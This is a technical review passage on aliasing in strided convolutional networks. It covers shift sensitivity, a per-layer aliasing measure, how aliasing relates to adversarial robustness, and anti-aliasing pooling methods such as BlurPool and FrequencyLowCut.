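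A 3 × 3 kernel can smooth a little. Along one axis, the network could learn the small blur from the previous section, $[1, 2, 1]/4$, which on an eight-pixel row passes 85% of frequency 1, 50% of frequency 2, 15% of frequency 3 and nothing of frequency 4. The Nyquist frequency after downsampling is 2, so this filter still allows some aliasing and also weakens frequencies that would not have aliased. Sharper filters need larger kernels, and a perfect one needs a kernel as wide as the feature map.

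Several small kernels in a row can act as one larger kernel, but only if no ReLU comes between them, since a ReLU may create new high frequencies. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore look at the operations between the last nonlinearity or skip connection and the subsampling step. Later operations cannot make up for insufficient filtering at this stage.

They tested this reasoning by adding fixed blur filters to a ResNet-50 at one type of location at a time. Averaged over three training runs, the unmodified network reached 76.49% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding a small blur at the strided 1 × 1 shortcuts raised the average to 77.15%. The same blur after the first layer, whose 7 × 7 kernels are large enough to act as blur filters, lowered it to 76.10%, and blurring at every layer lowered it to 73.91%. These results fit the idea that the shortcuts alias because 1 × 1 kernels cannot blur. The evidence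 is indirect, since accuracy can change for reasons other than aliasing.

### One-pixel shifts

Aliasing inside a network should also be visible from outside, in how its answers change when the image moves by one pixel. Many classifiers end by averaging each feature map over all positions. Suppose a row $v$ of length $N$ shifts by $d$ pixels before subsampling with stride 2. The zero-frequency coefficient of the result, which is proportional to its average, is

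$$Y[0] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V[0] + (-1)^d\, V[N/2]\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $d$. The second comes from the alternating pattern, whose sign flips with every one-pixel shift, as in the eight-pixel example. Without aliasing, the average would not change with the shift. Azulay and Weiss prove this for any feature map with no content above the Nyquist limit.

Azulay and Weiss then measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 1,000 random ImageNet images. With ordinary crops, three networks from the PyTorch library changed their predictions 6% to 7% of the time. With images shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background, the rate was 18% to 20%, and it approached 30% for some networks from the Keras library. Classifiers that they trained on the early layers of these networks changed their predictions less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose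 with depth, as expected if each stride adds some aliasing.

One comparison in their data fits the argument about kernel size. On ordinary crops, the Keras ResNet-50 changed its prediction 14% of the time, against 6% for the PyTorch version. The Keras version strides with 1 × 1 convolutions on its main path, while the PyTorch version strides with 3 × 3 convolutions. The two VGG16 networks changed their predictions at similar rates, 5% and 6%. The networks from the two libraries were also trained differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

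Removing subsampling altogether is a cleaner test. A small network without stride, trained on CIFAR-10, was perfectly invariant to shifts and reached about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as its counterpart with subsampling.

Shift sensitivity is a poor measure of how much a network aliases, because it depends on the images. It was close to zero for images that resembled the training set and close to 30% for unusual ones. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to tolerate shifts only for the kind of image they were trained on. Zhang's networks, which blur feature maps before subsampling, show the same dependence. Shifts still changed their predictions in about 15% of cases when the image was embedded at an unfamiliar size.

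A one-pixel shift also differs from an adversarial perturbation. At a sharp edge it can change a pixel by most of the brightness range, far more than 8/255, and it isn't optimised to cause errors. The experiments show that aliasing can affect the network's output, but not whether small perturbations act through it.

### A measure of aliasing for each layer

If aliasing makes networks vulnerable, robust networks might alias less. Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, a doctoral thesis that builds here on two papers from 2022, compares the two kinds of network with a measure of its own. For a strided convolution that turns a map of $2N \times 2N$ positions into one of $N \times N$, the procedure is as follows:

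1. Apply the learned filter with stride 2, as the network does, and take the Fourier transform of the output. Call it $G_{s2}$.
2. Apply the same filter with stride 1, which gives the full-sized map, and take its Fourier transform too. Divide each transform by its number of positions so that the coefficients are comparable.
3. Delete everything above the new Nyquist frequency from the full-sized transform. The $N$ lowest frequencies along each axis remain, and together they form $G_{s1}$, the transform of a perfectly downsampled map.
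4. Add up the absolute differences between $G_{s1}$ and $G_{s2}$ over all frequencies, and average over the $K$ feature maps:

$$AM = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{maps}} \lVert G_{s1} - G_{s2} \rVert_1.$$

By the alias-set formula, with the scaling in step 2, each coefficient of $G_{s2}$ is the plain sum of the four members of its alias set. Subtracting $G_{s1}$ removes the low-frequency member, leaving the other three. The measure is the total strength of the components that folded onto the output, and is zero if none did.

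The measure is absolute, so it grows with the size of the feature map. For noise-like maps, doubling the side length doubles the measure. Grabinski cites map size to explain why the second layer of WRN-28-10, one of the networks compared below, shows much more aliasing than the third.

This measure also grows with the size of the activations, which is a more serious problem. In the networks compared below, a batch-normalisation layer follows each strided convolution on the main path and rescales its output to a standard size. Halving the weights of that convolution and adjusting the normalisation's stored statistics to match would halve the measured aliasing but leave the network's predictions and robustness practically unchanged. Training recipes differ in how strongly they shrink weights, so two networks can differ on this measure even when the same share of the signal is aliased in both.

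### Standard and adversarially trained networks

The comparison covers two residual architectures trained on CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (WRN-28-10) and PreAct ResNet-18 (PRN-18). The adversarially trained models come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. The standard models used for comparison are two WRN-28-10 models (one from RobustBench and one that Grabinski trained) and one PRN-18 model.

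Under AutoAttack, the standard networks had a robust accuracy of zero. They also aliased much more than the adversarially trained networks at all four places where WRN-28-10 downsamples. The correlation between aliasing and robust accuracy was −0.87 on the main path of the second layer and −0.97 in its shortcut. In the third layer, it was −0.77 on the main path and −0.91 in the shortcut.

PRN-18 has one more downsampling layer, and most of its robust versions aliased less in the second and third layers. Grabinski found no significant difference in the fourth and deepest layer. He suggests that deep layers encode sparse, semantic features that are harder to disturb, but leaves the question open. Ribeiro and Schön also found the largest share of aliased components in the deepest part of the network, although they studied a different network on a different dataset. If both findings hold more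 widely, adversarial training does little to reduce aliasing where it is most common.

The correlations are strongest in the shortcuts, which are 1 × 1 convolutions and cannot smooth anything. This makes it hard to fully accept Grabinski's interpretation that robust networks have learned to downsample more accurately. Less aliasing in a shortcut has to come from smoother maps from earlier layers, weights that favour the smoother channels, or smaller activations.

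Two clusters of points can also produce correlations like these. Every standard network has zero robust accuracy and high aliasing, and every robust network has higher robust accuracy and lower aliasing, so a line through both groups fits well whether or not aliasing matters among the robust networks. A second experiment lets us check whether it does. Grabinski trained PRN-18 under several published schemes and measured the second layer at the end of training. One of these schemes, free adversarial training, saves time by using each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. The last row of the table is a 2020 scheme by Rice and colleagues.

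| Training of PRN-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Aliasing in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.29% | 0.00% | 12.12 |
| FGSM, full length | 90.85% | 7.05% | 9.31 |
| FGSM, stopped early by a PGD test | 80.16% | 39.76% | 6.14 |
| FGSM, stopped early by aliasing | 82.91% | 52.43% | 5.78 |
| Free adversarial training | 83.86% | 48.10% | 5.62 |
| PGD | 85.06% | 56.37% | 6.30 |
| Scheme of Rice and colleagues | 84.58% | 46.70% | 3.99 |

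The correlation between aliasing and accuracy under PGD is −0.90 across all seven rows and +0.19 without the first two, which are the networks with little or no robustness. Five points are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they don't suggest that less aliasing means more robustness among networks that are already robust. Of these five, the most robust network aliases the most, and the one that aliases least is the second least robust.

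### When FGSM training collapses

Following one network through its training avoids the problem of comparing different models. Training on FGSM examples takes little compute, but it can fail abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network remains robust to FGSM while its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

The 2022 version of this work called the FGSM collapse "robust overfitting". Some of the thesis's captions still use that term, but its main text uses the more common name. In the FrequencyLowCut paper, Grabinski and colleagues use "robust overfitting" for a separate problem that also affects PGD training.

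Grabinski tracked aliasing and PGD accuracy together during FGSM training. WRN-28-10 collapsed after 60 to 70 epochs and PRN-18 after about 180. In both, the aliasing measure jumped when PGD accuracy fell to zero and stayed high. Attacks on the collapsed network also moved towards higher frequencies.

This is better evidence than the comparison between models, because the architecture, data and training recipe are constant. It still does not show which change caused the other, since both appear at about the same time. Larger activations are again a possible explanation. The network's confidence also rose sharply at the collapse on both clean and attacked images, including its confidence in the wrong answers that PGD produced. Confidence often rises because activations grow, and an absolute measure of aliasing would grow with them.

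Whatever the cause, the jump is useful as an alarm. The usual way to catch the collapse is to attack the network with PGD after every epoch and stop when its accuracy drops. Grabinski replaces the attack with a rule based on aliasing:

1. After each epoch, measure aliasing on the main path and in the shortcut of the second layer, and take the mean of the two.
2. Compare this value with the median of all earlier epochs.
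3. If it exceeds the median by more than 33%, stop and go back to the last saved weights.

In five FGSM training runs, any threshold between 30% and 35% stopped the training at the same epoch as the PGD test. The check takes about 0.90 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.32 for PGD. But Grabinski chose the threshold by looking at these same runs, so they are not an independent test of it, and 33% may not suit other architectures or datasets.

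In the table, the network whose training was stopped based on aliasing has 52.43% accuracy under PGD, and the one stopped based on the PGD test has 39.76%. If both rules pick the same epoch, they return the same network, so the gap probably comes from some other difference between the two runs. Early stopping also leaves a network that has not finished learning, a limitation that the thesis acknowledges. Testing whether preventing the aliasing would prevent the collapse requires changing the downsampling layers, which a later section discusses.

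### Changing the pooling instead of the training

The networks compared so far were trained differently, and adversarial training changes more than aliasing. Small perturbations often contain high frequencies. A network that learns to ignore those frequencies may well produce smoother feature maps, which alias less at any stride. Aliasing and vulnerability would then both decrease even if neither affected the other.

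In a small experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Grabinski varied only the downsampling layer of a network. Grabinski trained each version with and without FGSM examples and attacked it with AutoAttack at a limit of 0.3. The values are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Downsampling | Aliasing, standard training | Aliasing, FGSM training | Robust accuracy, FGSM training |
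|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 8.91 ± 2.17 | 9.15 ± 5.42 | 54.97% ± 38.98 |
| Max pooling | 29.07 ± 2.10 | 11.49 ± 0.98 | 25.05% ± 10.21 |
| Average pooling | 18.50 ± 0.95 | 16.75 ± 2.11 | 55.86% ± 35.55 |

After standard training, all three had zero robust accuracy, although max pooling aliased three times as much as strided convolution. After FGSM training, average pooling aliased the most but had the highest robust accuracy by a small margin, and strided convolution aliased no less than after standard training. The very wide spread in robust accuracy suggests that some runs collapsed, so the ranking means little.

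An earlier version of the experiment, with one run per network, appeared to support the hypothesis much more strongly. Aliasing fell with FGSM training for all three types of layer, from 7.18 to 5.21 for strided convolution and from 7.92 to 4.36 for average pooling, and the two types that aliased least were far more robust than max pooling. Only the poor showing of max pooling held up in the rerun. Average pooling also had about twice the aliasing of learned convolutions in the rerun, although it is a low-pass filter by construction. This is easier to explain by larger activations than by worse filtering.

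Networks without strides can be just as easy to fool. Grabinski also trained a fully connected network on MNIST, with about as many parameters as the convolutional one. It reached 97.68% accuracy on clean digits and zero under attack. The convolutional network was more robust at small perturbation sizes, but the fully connected one was more robust from about 0.07 upwards. Aliasing is therefore not necessary for vulnerability, at least in networks this simple, though it could still make convolutional networks more vulnerable.

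Anti-aliasing alone does not reproduce all the effects of adversarial training. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures curvature, which is how sharply the path of a network's internal representations bends as a video plays. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training reduced curvature to below that of the video itself, while Zhang's anti-aliasing reduced it only slightly compared with the standard network. This difference makes it less likely that adversarial training works mainly by suppressing aliasing, although curvature is not a measure of robustness.

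A relative measure would deal with the problem of scale. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses an aliasing ratio, the fraction of a feature map's power that lies above the Nyquist frequency. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change this ratio. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image, mean accuracy declined gradually as the ratio rose. That result concerns ordinary rather than robust accuracy, and images full of fine detail may be harder to segment for reasons other than aliasing. Correlating the ratio with robust accuracy among only the adversarially trained RobustBench networks would also address the problem of the two clusters.

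## Do harmful perturbations lie at the frequencies that aliasing predicts?

Examining the perturbations is a more direct way to check whether attacks exploit aliasing, because comparing the amount of aliasing in whole networks cannot show this. If a stride folds one frequency onto another that the later layers respond to strongly, faint stripes at the first frequency should be unusually harmful.

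### The predicted frequencies

A typical ImageNet classifier takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and halves its width and height five times, down to 7 × 7. Along one axis, the image can hold waves of 0 to 112 cycles. The first stride of 2 lowers the Nyquist frequency to 56 cycles, and a wave of $f$ cycles, where $f$ is above 56, becomes a wave of $112 - f$ cycles. Stripes of 110 cycles become a wave of two cycles, and stripes of 112 cycles, the finest the image can hold, become a constant. Each later stride aliases a lower range of frequencies in the same way.

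| Stride | Map size before and after | Cycles that alias here for the first time | The one that becomes constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 224 → 112 | 57–112 | 112 |
| Second | 112 → 56 | 29–56 | 56 |
| Third | 56 → 28 | 15–28 | 28 |
| Fourth | 28 → 14 | 8–14 | 14 |
| Fifth | 14 → 7 | 4–7 | 7 |

With a total stride of 32, frequencies that differ by a multiple of 7 become indistinguishable in the last feature map, and only waves of up to 3 cycles across the image reach it without aliasing.

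The simplest aliasing hypothesis, which covers only the first stride, predicts the most harm near 112 cycles. This prediction holds only if the filter before the stride passes such fine stripes. The standard ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all start with a 7 × 7 convolution, which is large enough that it could blur out most of these stripes. If it does, the harmful frequencies would be those that alias at a later stride. According to the table, these can lie almost anywhere in the spectrum, including at frequencies that most people would call low. The general hypothesis, that aliasing at any stride can cause the harm, is therefore hard to refute with a spectrum alone.

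Aliasing predicts a much more specific pattern for a purely linear network that ends by averaging its last feature map. The average keeps only that map's zero frequency, so a wave could affect the output only if both of its indices were multiples of 7, which is true of one frequency in 49. A map of the network's sensitivity would then be a grid of isolated points.

The baseline for comparison is random noise spread evenly over all frequencies, which already has three quarters of its power above the first stride's Nyquist frequency on at least one axis. An attack would therefore support the aliasing explanation only if it had a larger share of its power at these frequencies than noise does, or a pattern that noise lacks.

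### One frequency at a time

Tsuzuku and Sato tested single frequencies directly. Their attack adds one stripe pattern, with a fixed phase, to all colour channels of every image. They tried each frequency on one batch of images and kept the one that changed the most predictions, so the attacker needs only the predicted labels. On ImageNet, they chose a single frequency for all four architectures. The table gives fool ratios at a limit of 10/255.

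| Dataset | Network | Random noise | Single frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 8.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 6.8% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5.4% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 11.5% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% |

At 20/255, the same ImageNet pattern changed 62% to 76% of predictions. The best published universal perturbations, which require access to a model and training images, changed 46% to 65% at 10/255, so a plain sinusoid comes fairly close.

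Perturbation size doesn't explain the gap between the stripes and random noise. If the noise was uniform within the limit, its ℓ2 norm was only about 18% smaller than that of the stripes. Turning one pixel white almost never changed a prediction, even though it changes each channel by up to 1 in ℓ2 norm, about as much as the stripes do on CIFAR-10 (0.9).

These results establish that convolutional networks are sensitive to certain Fourier directions, but they provide little evidence about aliasing, because linear networks have this sensitivity even without a stride. The comparison with a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, has the same limitation. On most datasets, the perceptron had no especially sensitive frequencies and was less affected by the stripes. But it has neither strides nor shared filters, and either difference from the convolutional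 networks could explain the result. A convolutional network without strides would have been a better control.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LeNet and DenseNet were less sensitive than the other two architectures. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to max pooling, which mixes frequencies.

This explanation looks doubtful. In its standard design, VGG downsamples only by max pooling, yet it was the second most sensitive network on CIFAR-10 and the most sensitive on ImageNet. The standard DenseNet for small images uses average pooling, a crude blur, so its lower sensitivity might count in favour of aliasing. Neither inference is secure, because the architectures differ in many other ways.

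On ImageNet, all four networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. This contradicts the simplest aliasing account, in which sensitivity peaks near 112 cycles. It is still consistent with aliasing at later strides, where low and middle frequencies can fold, as the table above shows.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues independently made similar maps in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). A WideResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet did too, but the published ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles per axis, so it can't show what happens near 112. Their stripes were stronger, with an amplitude of roughly 45/255 per channel on CIFAR-10 and 25/255 on ImageNet.

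The regions of sensitivity are broad, which rules out the purely linear prediction that networks are sensitive only at isolated frequencies. Nonlinear steps must let most of the other frequencies through to the output, and they can do this without subsampling. In the earlier example, the ReLU also raised the wave's average from zero to a quarter, so even a network with no stride can turn a high frequency partly into a constant.

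### The spectra of optimised attacks

An attack such as PGD can use any mixture of frequencies, so the spectrum of its perturbations shows which ones the gradient emphasises. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Yin and colleagues found PGD perturbations spread evenly across frequencies, with more high-frequency content than natural images but no more than random noise. This fits Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's description of adversarial perturbations as often resembling white noise, though their hand-made attack used the highest frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the PGD perturbations shifted to low frequencies, with a spectrum like that of natural images.

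Grabinski's thesis work on AutoAttack shows the same shift. The perturbations were mostly low-frequency for robust networks but could also contain middle and high frequencies for standard ones. Grabinski takes this and the move towards high frequencies when FGSM training collapsed as a sign that attacks exploit aliasing.

The shift in the perturbations' frequencies at the collapse is limited as evidence, as is the jump in aliasing that came with it, since a network that starts to respond to fine detail for any reason would show both. The standard network also complicates the interpretation, because it aliased more than the collapsed network, yet its perturbations included middle frequencies that were largely missing after the collapse.

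Attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, such as FGSM and PGD, also produce some high frequencies because they take the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square one. A square wave with $k$ cycles contains a component at $3k$ with a third of the strength, another at $5k$ with a fifth, and so on. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) points out these extra frequencies and reports similar overall patterns with ℓ2 attacks, which don't add them.

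### The same strides, different frequencies

If strides determined the harmful frequencies, networks with the same strides should share them. Krishnamachari's group tested something close to this. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure sensitivity in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and average it over the colour channels.
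2. Take its Fourier transform. With unitary scaling, this equals the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients.
3. Add up the power in rings of equal distance from zero frequency, and divide by the total.
4. Average the result over 1,000 validation images.

A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 was most sensitive to high frequencies. The same architecture trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with images of the same size, was most sensitive to low ones. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. The difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is some of the clearest evidence on this question, because neither the strides nor the image size can explain it.

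Outer rings contain more coefficients than inner ones, so even a flat gradient spectrum would appear to peak at high frequencies when summed over rings. This may be why the CIFAR-10 result looks different from the even spread that Yin and colleagues found. It can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since the rings are the same for both.

Maiya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. They restricted PGD to one frequency band at a time. High-frequency attacks worked best against normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, while ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks were more sensitive to low and middle frequencies. The pattern was much the same for ResNet-18 and VGG-16. It also persisted when they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training, so image size is not the main cause. *A Spectral Perspective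 towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the same pattern for TinyImageNet but finds CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable at both ends of the spectrum.

The dataset comparisons show that the learned filters matter more than the stride in determining which frequencies are harmful. None of the evidence here rules out aliasing, because the alias-set formula multiplies each frequency by a filter response, and the filters depend on the training data.

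Krishnamachari and colleagues showed the same thing more directly by adding a penalty to the training loss on the share of the gradient's power in unwanted frequency bands. With the architecture unchanged, this shifted the network's sensitivity to low, middle or high frequencies as intended, and PGD perturbations shifted with it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 87.1% for the low-frequency version and to 93.5% for the high-frequency one. The match between attack and sensitivity is unsurprising because PGD follows the gradient, so an attack's spectrum and its target's sensitivity are not independent evidence.

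The frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its architecture, but comparisons between architectures have not isolated the effect of strides. On ImageNet, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a Vision Transformer to middle and high ones. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite tendency on CIFAR-10, where attacks on Vision Transformers had more low-frequency energy than attacks on a ResNet-18. A Vision Transformer is also a poor control for aliasing, because it cuts the image into patches and applies the same linear map to each, which amounts to a strided convolution with a very large stride.

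Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute high-frequency perturbations to small shared filters and the solutions that gradient training tends to find (a later section examines this argument). Their linear theory contains no subsampling, so it doesn't rely on aliasing. Both their theory and aliasing predict high-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10, so finding more of these attacks would not help to choose between the two explanations.

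### A test that could single out aliasing

Aliasing, unlike the competing explanations, predicts that sensitivity is linked between frequencies exactly $N/s$ apart. Small filters link neighbouring frequencies instead. Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 × 3 convolutions to respond to one frequency and found that they also responded to its neighbours, which explains why sensitive frequencies come in clusters. Frequencies that alias together are usually far apart, so the two effects are easy to distinguish.

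The gradient of the loss contains the necessary information. Suppose a strided layer with filters $h_1, \dots, h_M$ acts on a row of $N$ pixels with circular padding. Let $G$ be the transform of the loss gradient with respect to the row, and $Q_m$ the transform of the gradient with respect to the layer's $m$-th output. Then

$$G[k] = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \overline{H_m[k]}\; Q_m\!\left[k \bmod \tfrac{N}{s}\right].$$

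This holds however nonlinear the later layers are. All members of an alias set share the same values $Q_m$ and differ only in the filter responses. Their gradients must rise and fall together from image to image if there is a single filter, but they can vary independently if there are many, because different channels can distinguish the frequencies. The strength of the link between their gradients therefore has to be measured.

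One suitable measure, for a stride of 2, is the coherence between partners,

$$C[k] = \frac{\big|\big\langle G[k]\,\overline{G[k+N/2]}\big\rangle\big|}{\sqrt{\big\langle |G[k]|^2\big\rangle\,\big\langle |G[k+N/2]|^2\big\rangle}},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over many images, each shifted by a random number of pixels. In a network that treats every position alike, shifting the image by one pixel reverses the sign of the product in the numerator, so the average is zero. A stride of 2 treats odd and even positions differently, and the terms need not cancel. The coherence is 1 for a layer with a single filter and close to 0 if the channels keep the partners apart. Frequencies that are not alias partners provide a control.

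The published measurements cannot replace this test. Ring sums discard phase and direction, Maiya and colleagues' 64 bands are too coarse, and single-frequency attacks never combine two frequencies that alias together. Per-frequency tests of anti-aliased networks, which a later section covers, are closer to what is needed, but a blur changes the filter responses as well as the aliasing.

A useful second test would be to change the stride while keeping the filter sizes and the data the same. With a stride of 2 in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, frequencies 16 indices apart alias together. A stride of 4 also aliases frequencies 8 indices apart, so new links should appear at that spacing. If the sensitive frequencies depend on the filter size or the dataset instead, they should stay roughly where they were. The test could start with the stride-free CIFAR-10 network that Azulay and Weiss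 trained. If that network were just as sensitive to the same stripes, aliasing could not explain the sensitivity.

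## How can a network downsample without aliasing?

A network without strides avoids aliasing from downsampling, but Zhang estimates that its second to fifth stages would need 4, 16, 64 and 256 times the usual computation. The designs below keep the stride and remove high frequencies before it. They differ in how completely they remove those frequencies and in how much useful detail they lose.

### A fixed blur before subsampling

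Zhang's method, BlurPool, replaces a max-pooling layer with three steps:

1. Take the maximum of the window at every position (a dense maximum).
2. Blur the result with a small, fixed low-pass filter.
3. Keep every second row and column.

Max pooling has to be split into a maximum and a subsampling step so that the blur filter can be applied between them. Blurring before the maximum works less well because the maximum then creates new high frequencies. When Zhang blurred first, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.6% on CIFAR-10 with a seven-weight filter.

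In the earlier max-pooling example, a one-pixel shift changed the output from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur $[1, 2, 1]/4$ between the max and the subsampling, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both outputs now average 0.75 because the blur completely removes the alternating pattern. They still differ because the blur only halves the wave exactly at the new Nyquist frequency.

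For a strided convolution, Zhang computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, then blurs and subsamples. Average pooling already blurs, so he only replaces its filter with a stronger one.

He tested three main filters, $[1, 1]$, $[1, 2, 1]$ and $[1, 4, 6, 4, 1]$, each divided by its sum and applied along both axes. On an eight-pixel row, the third filter passes 2% of frequency 3, compared with 15% for the second, but it also keeps less of frequency 1, 73% compared with 85%. Short filters cannot avoid this trade-off. In a network that generates images, the second filter lowered a measure of fine variation in the output from 7.48 to 6.25, while real images scored 7.80. This filter mostly preserved image quality, but wider ones reduced it.

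The extra computation is small. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the dense maximum added 3.0% to the time of a forward pass, and the blur added another 5.5% to 9.3%, depending on its width.

Zhang did not apply BlurPool to the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet-v2, because evaluating that layer at every position of a full-sized image would take too much computation. The finest stripes in an image can therefore still alias there, unless the learned filters happen to remove them. Tests of these networks mainly measure the effect of BlurPool at the later strides.

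Zhang found that adding the blur also made the learned convolution filters smoother throughout the network, so a BlurPool network differs from the original in more than its aliasing. When he let training adjust the blur weights too, agreement between predictions on shifted copies of an image fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight filter. This suggests that ordinary training does little to preserve a good low-pass filter.

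Vasconcelos and colleagues put the blur between the convolution and the ReLU, so it does not remove the high frequencies that the ReLU creates. The next layer may use those frequencies, but they can alias at the next stride. This order can also require less computation. Convolution and blur are both linear, so swapping them does not change the output, except near the borders. The network can then blur first and compute the convolution only at the positions it keeps. With a ReLU between the two, it must compute the convolution at every position, which takes four times as much arithmetic when the stride is 2.

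### A blur that depends on the content

One blur rarely suits a whole feature map. A noisy background may need a strong blur that would smear the edges of the object in front of it. Zou and colleagues therefore let the network predict the blur:

1. A small convolutional block reads the feature map and outputs $k^2$ filter weights for every position and every group of channels.
2. A softmax makes each set of weights positive, with a sum of one.
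3. The layer applies each filter at its own position, then subsamples.

The channels are divided into eight groups, and the channels in each group share a filter. With 3 × 3 filters, the extra block outputs 72 numbers per position, whereas separate filters for 256 channels would require 2,304.

The softmax does not guarantee low-pass filters, although that is its purpose. Nonnegative weights that sum to one leave a constant unchanged and cannot amplify any wave, but they do not necessarily weaken high frequencies. The weights 0, 1, 0 pass everything, and the weights ½, 0, ½ pass the alternating pattern at full strength. The layer can therefore learn to alias if that lowers the training loss. Filters that vary from place to place can also create new frequencies, as a ReLU does.

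The trained filters blurred most where the image had fine structure, such as foliage and the outlines of birds, and least in smooth areas. This reduces aliasing but partly conflicts with the aim of protecting edges. On ImageNet, a fixed 3 × 3 blur raised the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 77.7% to 78.4%, and a fixed 5 × 5 blur left it at 77.7%. Adaptive blurs of the same sizes reached 79.0% and 78.6%. The wide fixed blur probably removes useful detail that the adaptive one keeps, but the adaptive layer also has extra trainable weights, which could explain part of the gain.

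A network can also protect detail by resampling its feature maps before the stride. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, the 2025 paper that introduced the aliasing ratio, samples a map more densely where it contains fine structure. This stretches the structure and lowers its frequency, and a later upsampling step reverses the stretching.

### Wavelet pooling

A wavelet transform splits a row into a smooth part and a detail part by applying a low-pass and a high-pass filter and keeping every second value of each result. On an image, this produces four small maps, one smooth and three with detail in different directions. Wavelet pooling keeps the smooth map and discards the other three. *Frequency Pooling* describes a version by Williams and Li that repeats the split until the map is small enough. Grabinski and colleagues compare their method with a later version by Li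 and colleagues, which also relies on the low-frequency part.

The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, uses the filters $[1, 1]$ and $[1, -1]$. An earlier section showed that their aliasing terms cancel only when both channels are present. Haar pooling keeps only the $[1, 1]$ channel, so it is the same as average pooling up to a constant factor and has the same 38% leak at frequency 3.

Longer wavelet filters have a sharper cut-off, but every orthogonal wavelet passes a wave at the new Nyquist frequency at 71% of its amplitude, because the squared responses at two alias partners always have the same sum. Downsampling with a wavelet takes as much computation as applying a short filter.

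A network can also keep all four maps as separate channels. It then halves the height and width without losing information, although each channel by itself still aliases. Tarafdar (2026), in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, builds layers from such filter banks, which allow perfect reconstruction of the input. Some use wavelets and others use shearlets, which separate structures by direction more finely. Networks built from these layers analyse audio, textures and brain scans. The layers also have learnable gains for the bands, and if these gains become unequal, the aliasing in a subsampled wavelet bank no longer cancels exactly.

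### Cutting the spectrum

The most direct approach is to delete the high frequencies in the Fourier domain. *Frequency Pooling* and FrequencyLowCut pooling, the method of Grabinski and colleagues, both do this. For a stride of 2, the steps are as follows:

1. Compute the layer's dense output, as in BlurPool, and take the Fourier transform of each feature map.
2. Keep the lowest half of the frequencies along each axis, which is a quarter of all coefficients.
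3. Apply the inverse transform at the smaller size, with a constant factor to keep the brightness right.

A quarter of the coefficients describes a map with a quarter of the positions, so no separate subsampling step is needed. The result is the same as filtering with a perfect low-pass filter and then subsampling.

*Frequency Pooling* proves that cropping out the high frequencies gives the small map from which the original can be reconstructed with the least squared error, where reconstruction means enlarging the map by adding zeros for the missing frequencies. The squared error is the error in the low frequencies plus the energy of the deleted high ones. Cropping makes the first part zero, and no choice of values for the small map can reduce the second. However, the theorem concerns reconstruction, and classification may depend more on fine detail than on an accurate copy of the rest.

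When the output has an even size, the crop still distorts the wave at the new Nyquist frequency. In a row of eight reduced to four, this wave occupies indices 2 and 6, and the crop keeps only one of them, so how much of the wave survives depends on its phase. *Frequency Pooling* uses odd padding to avoid this and describes the error without the padding as acceptable.

FrequencyLowCut pooling requires a Fourier transform and an inverse transform for every feature map. The number of operations in these transforms grows slightly faster than the number of positions, whereas a small blur needs a fixed number of operations per position. The stride determines the cut-off, so there is nothing to tune. Arya and colleagues used both FrequencyLowCut pooling and BlurPool in their 2025 chest X-ray networks.

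### Ringing at a sharp cut-off

A perfect cut-off in the frequency domain leaves ripples next to edges in the image, an effect called ringing. The ripples appear because the cut-off removes the high frequencies that would have cancelled them. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (*Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, 2023) noticed ringing around the head of a zebra after FrequencyLowCut pooling. Ringing is not aliasing, because every low frequency in the output has the right strength.

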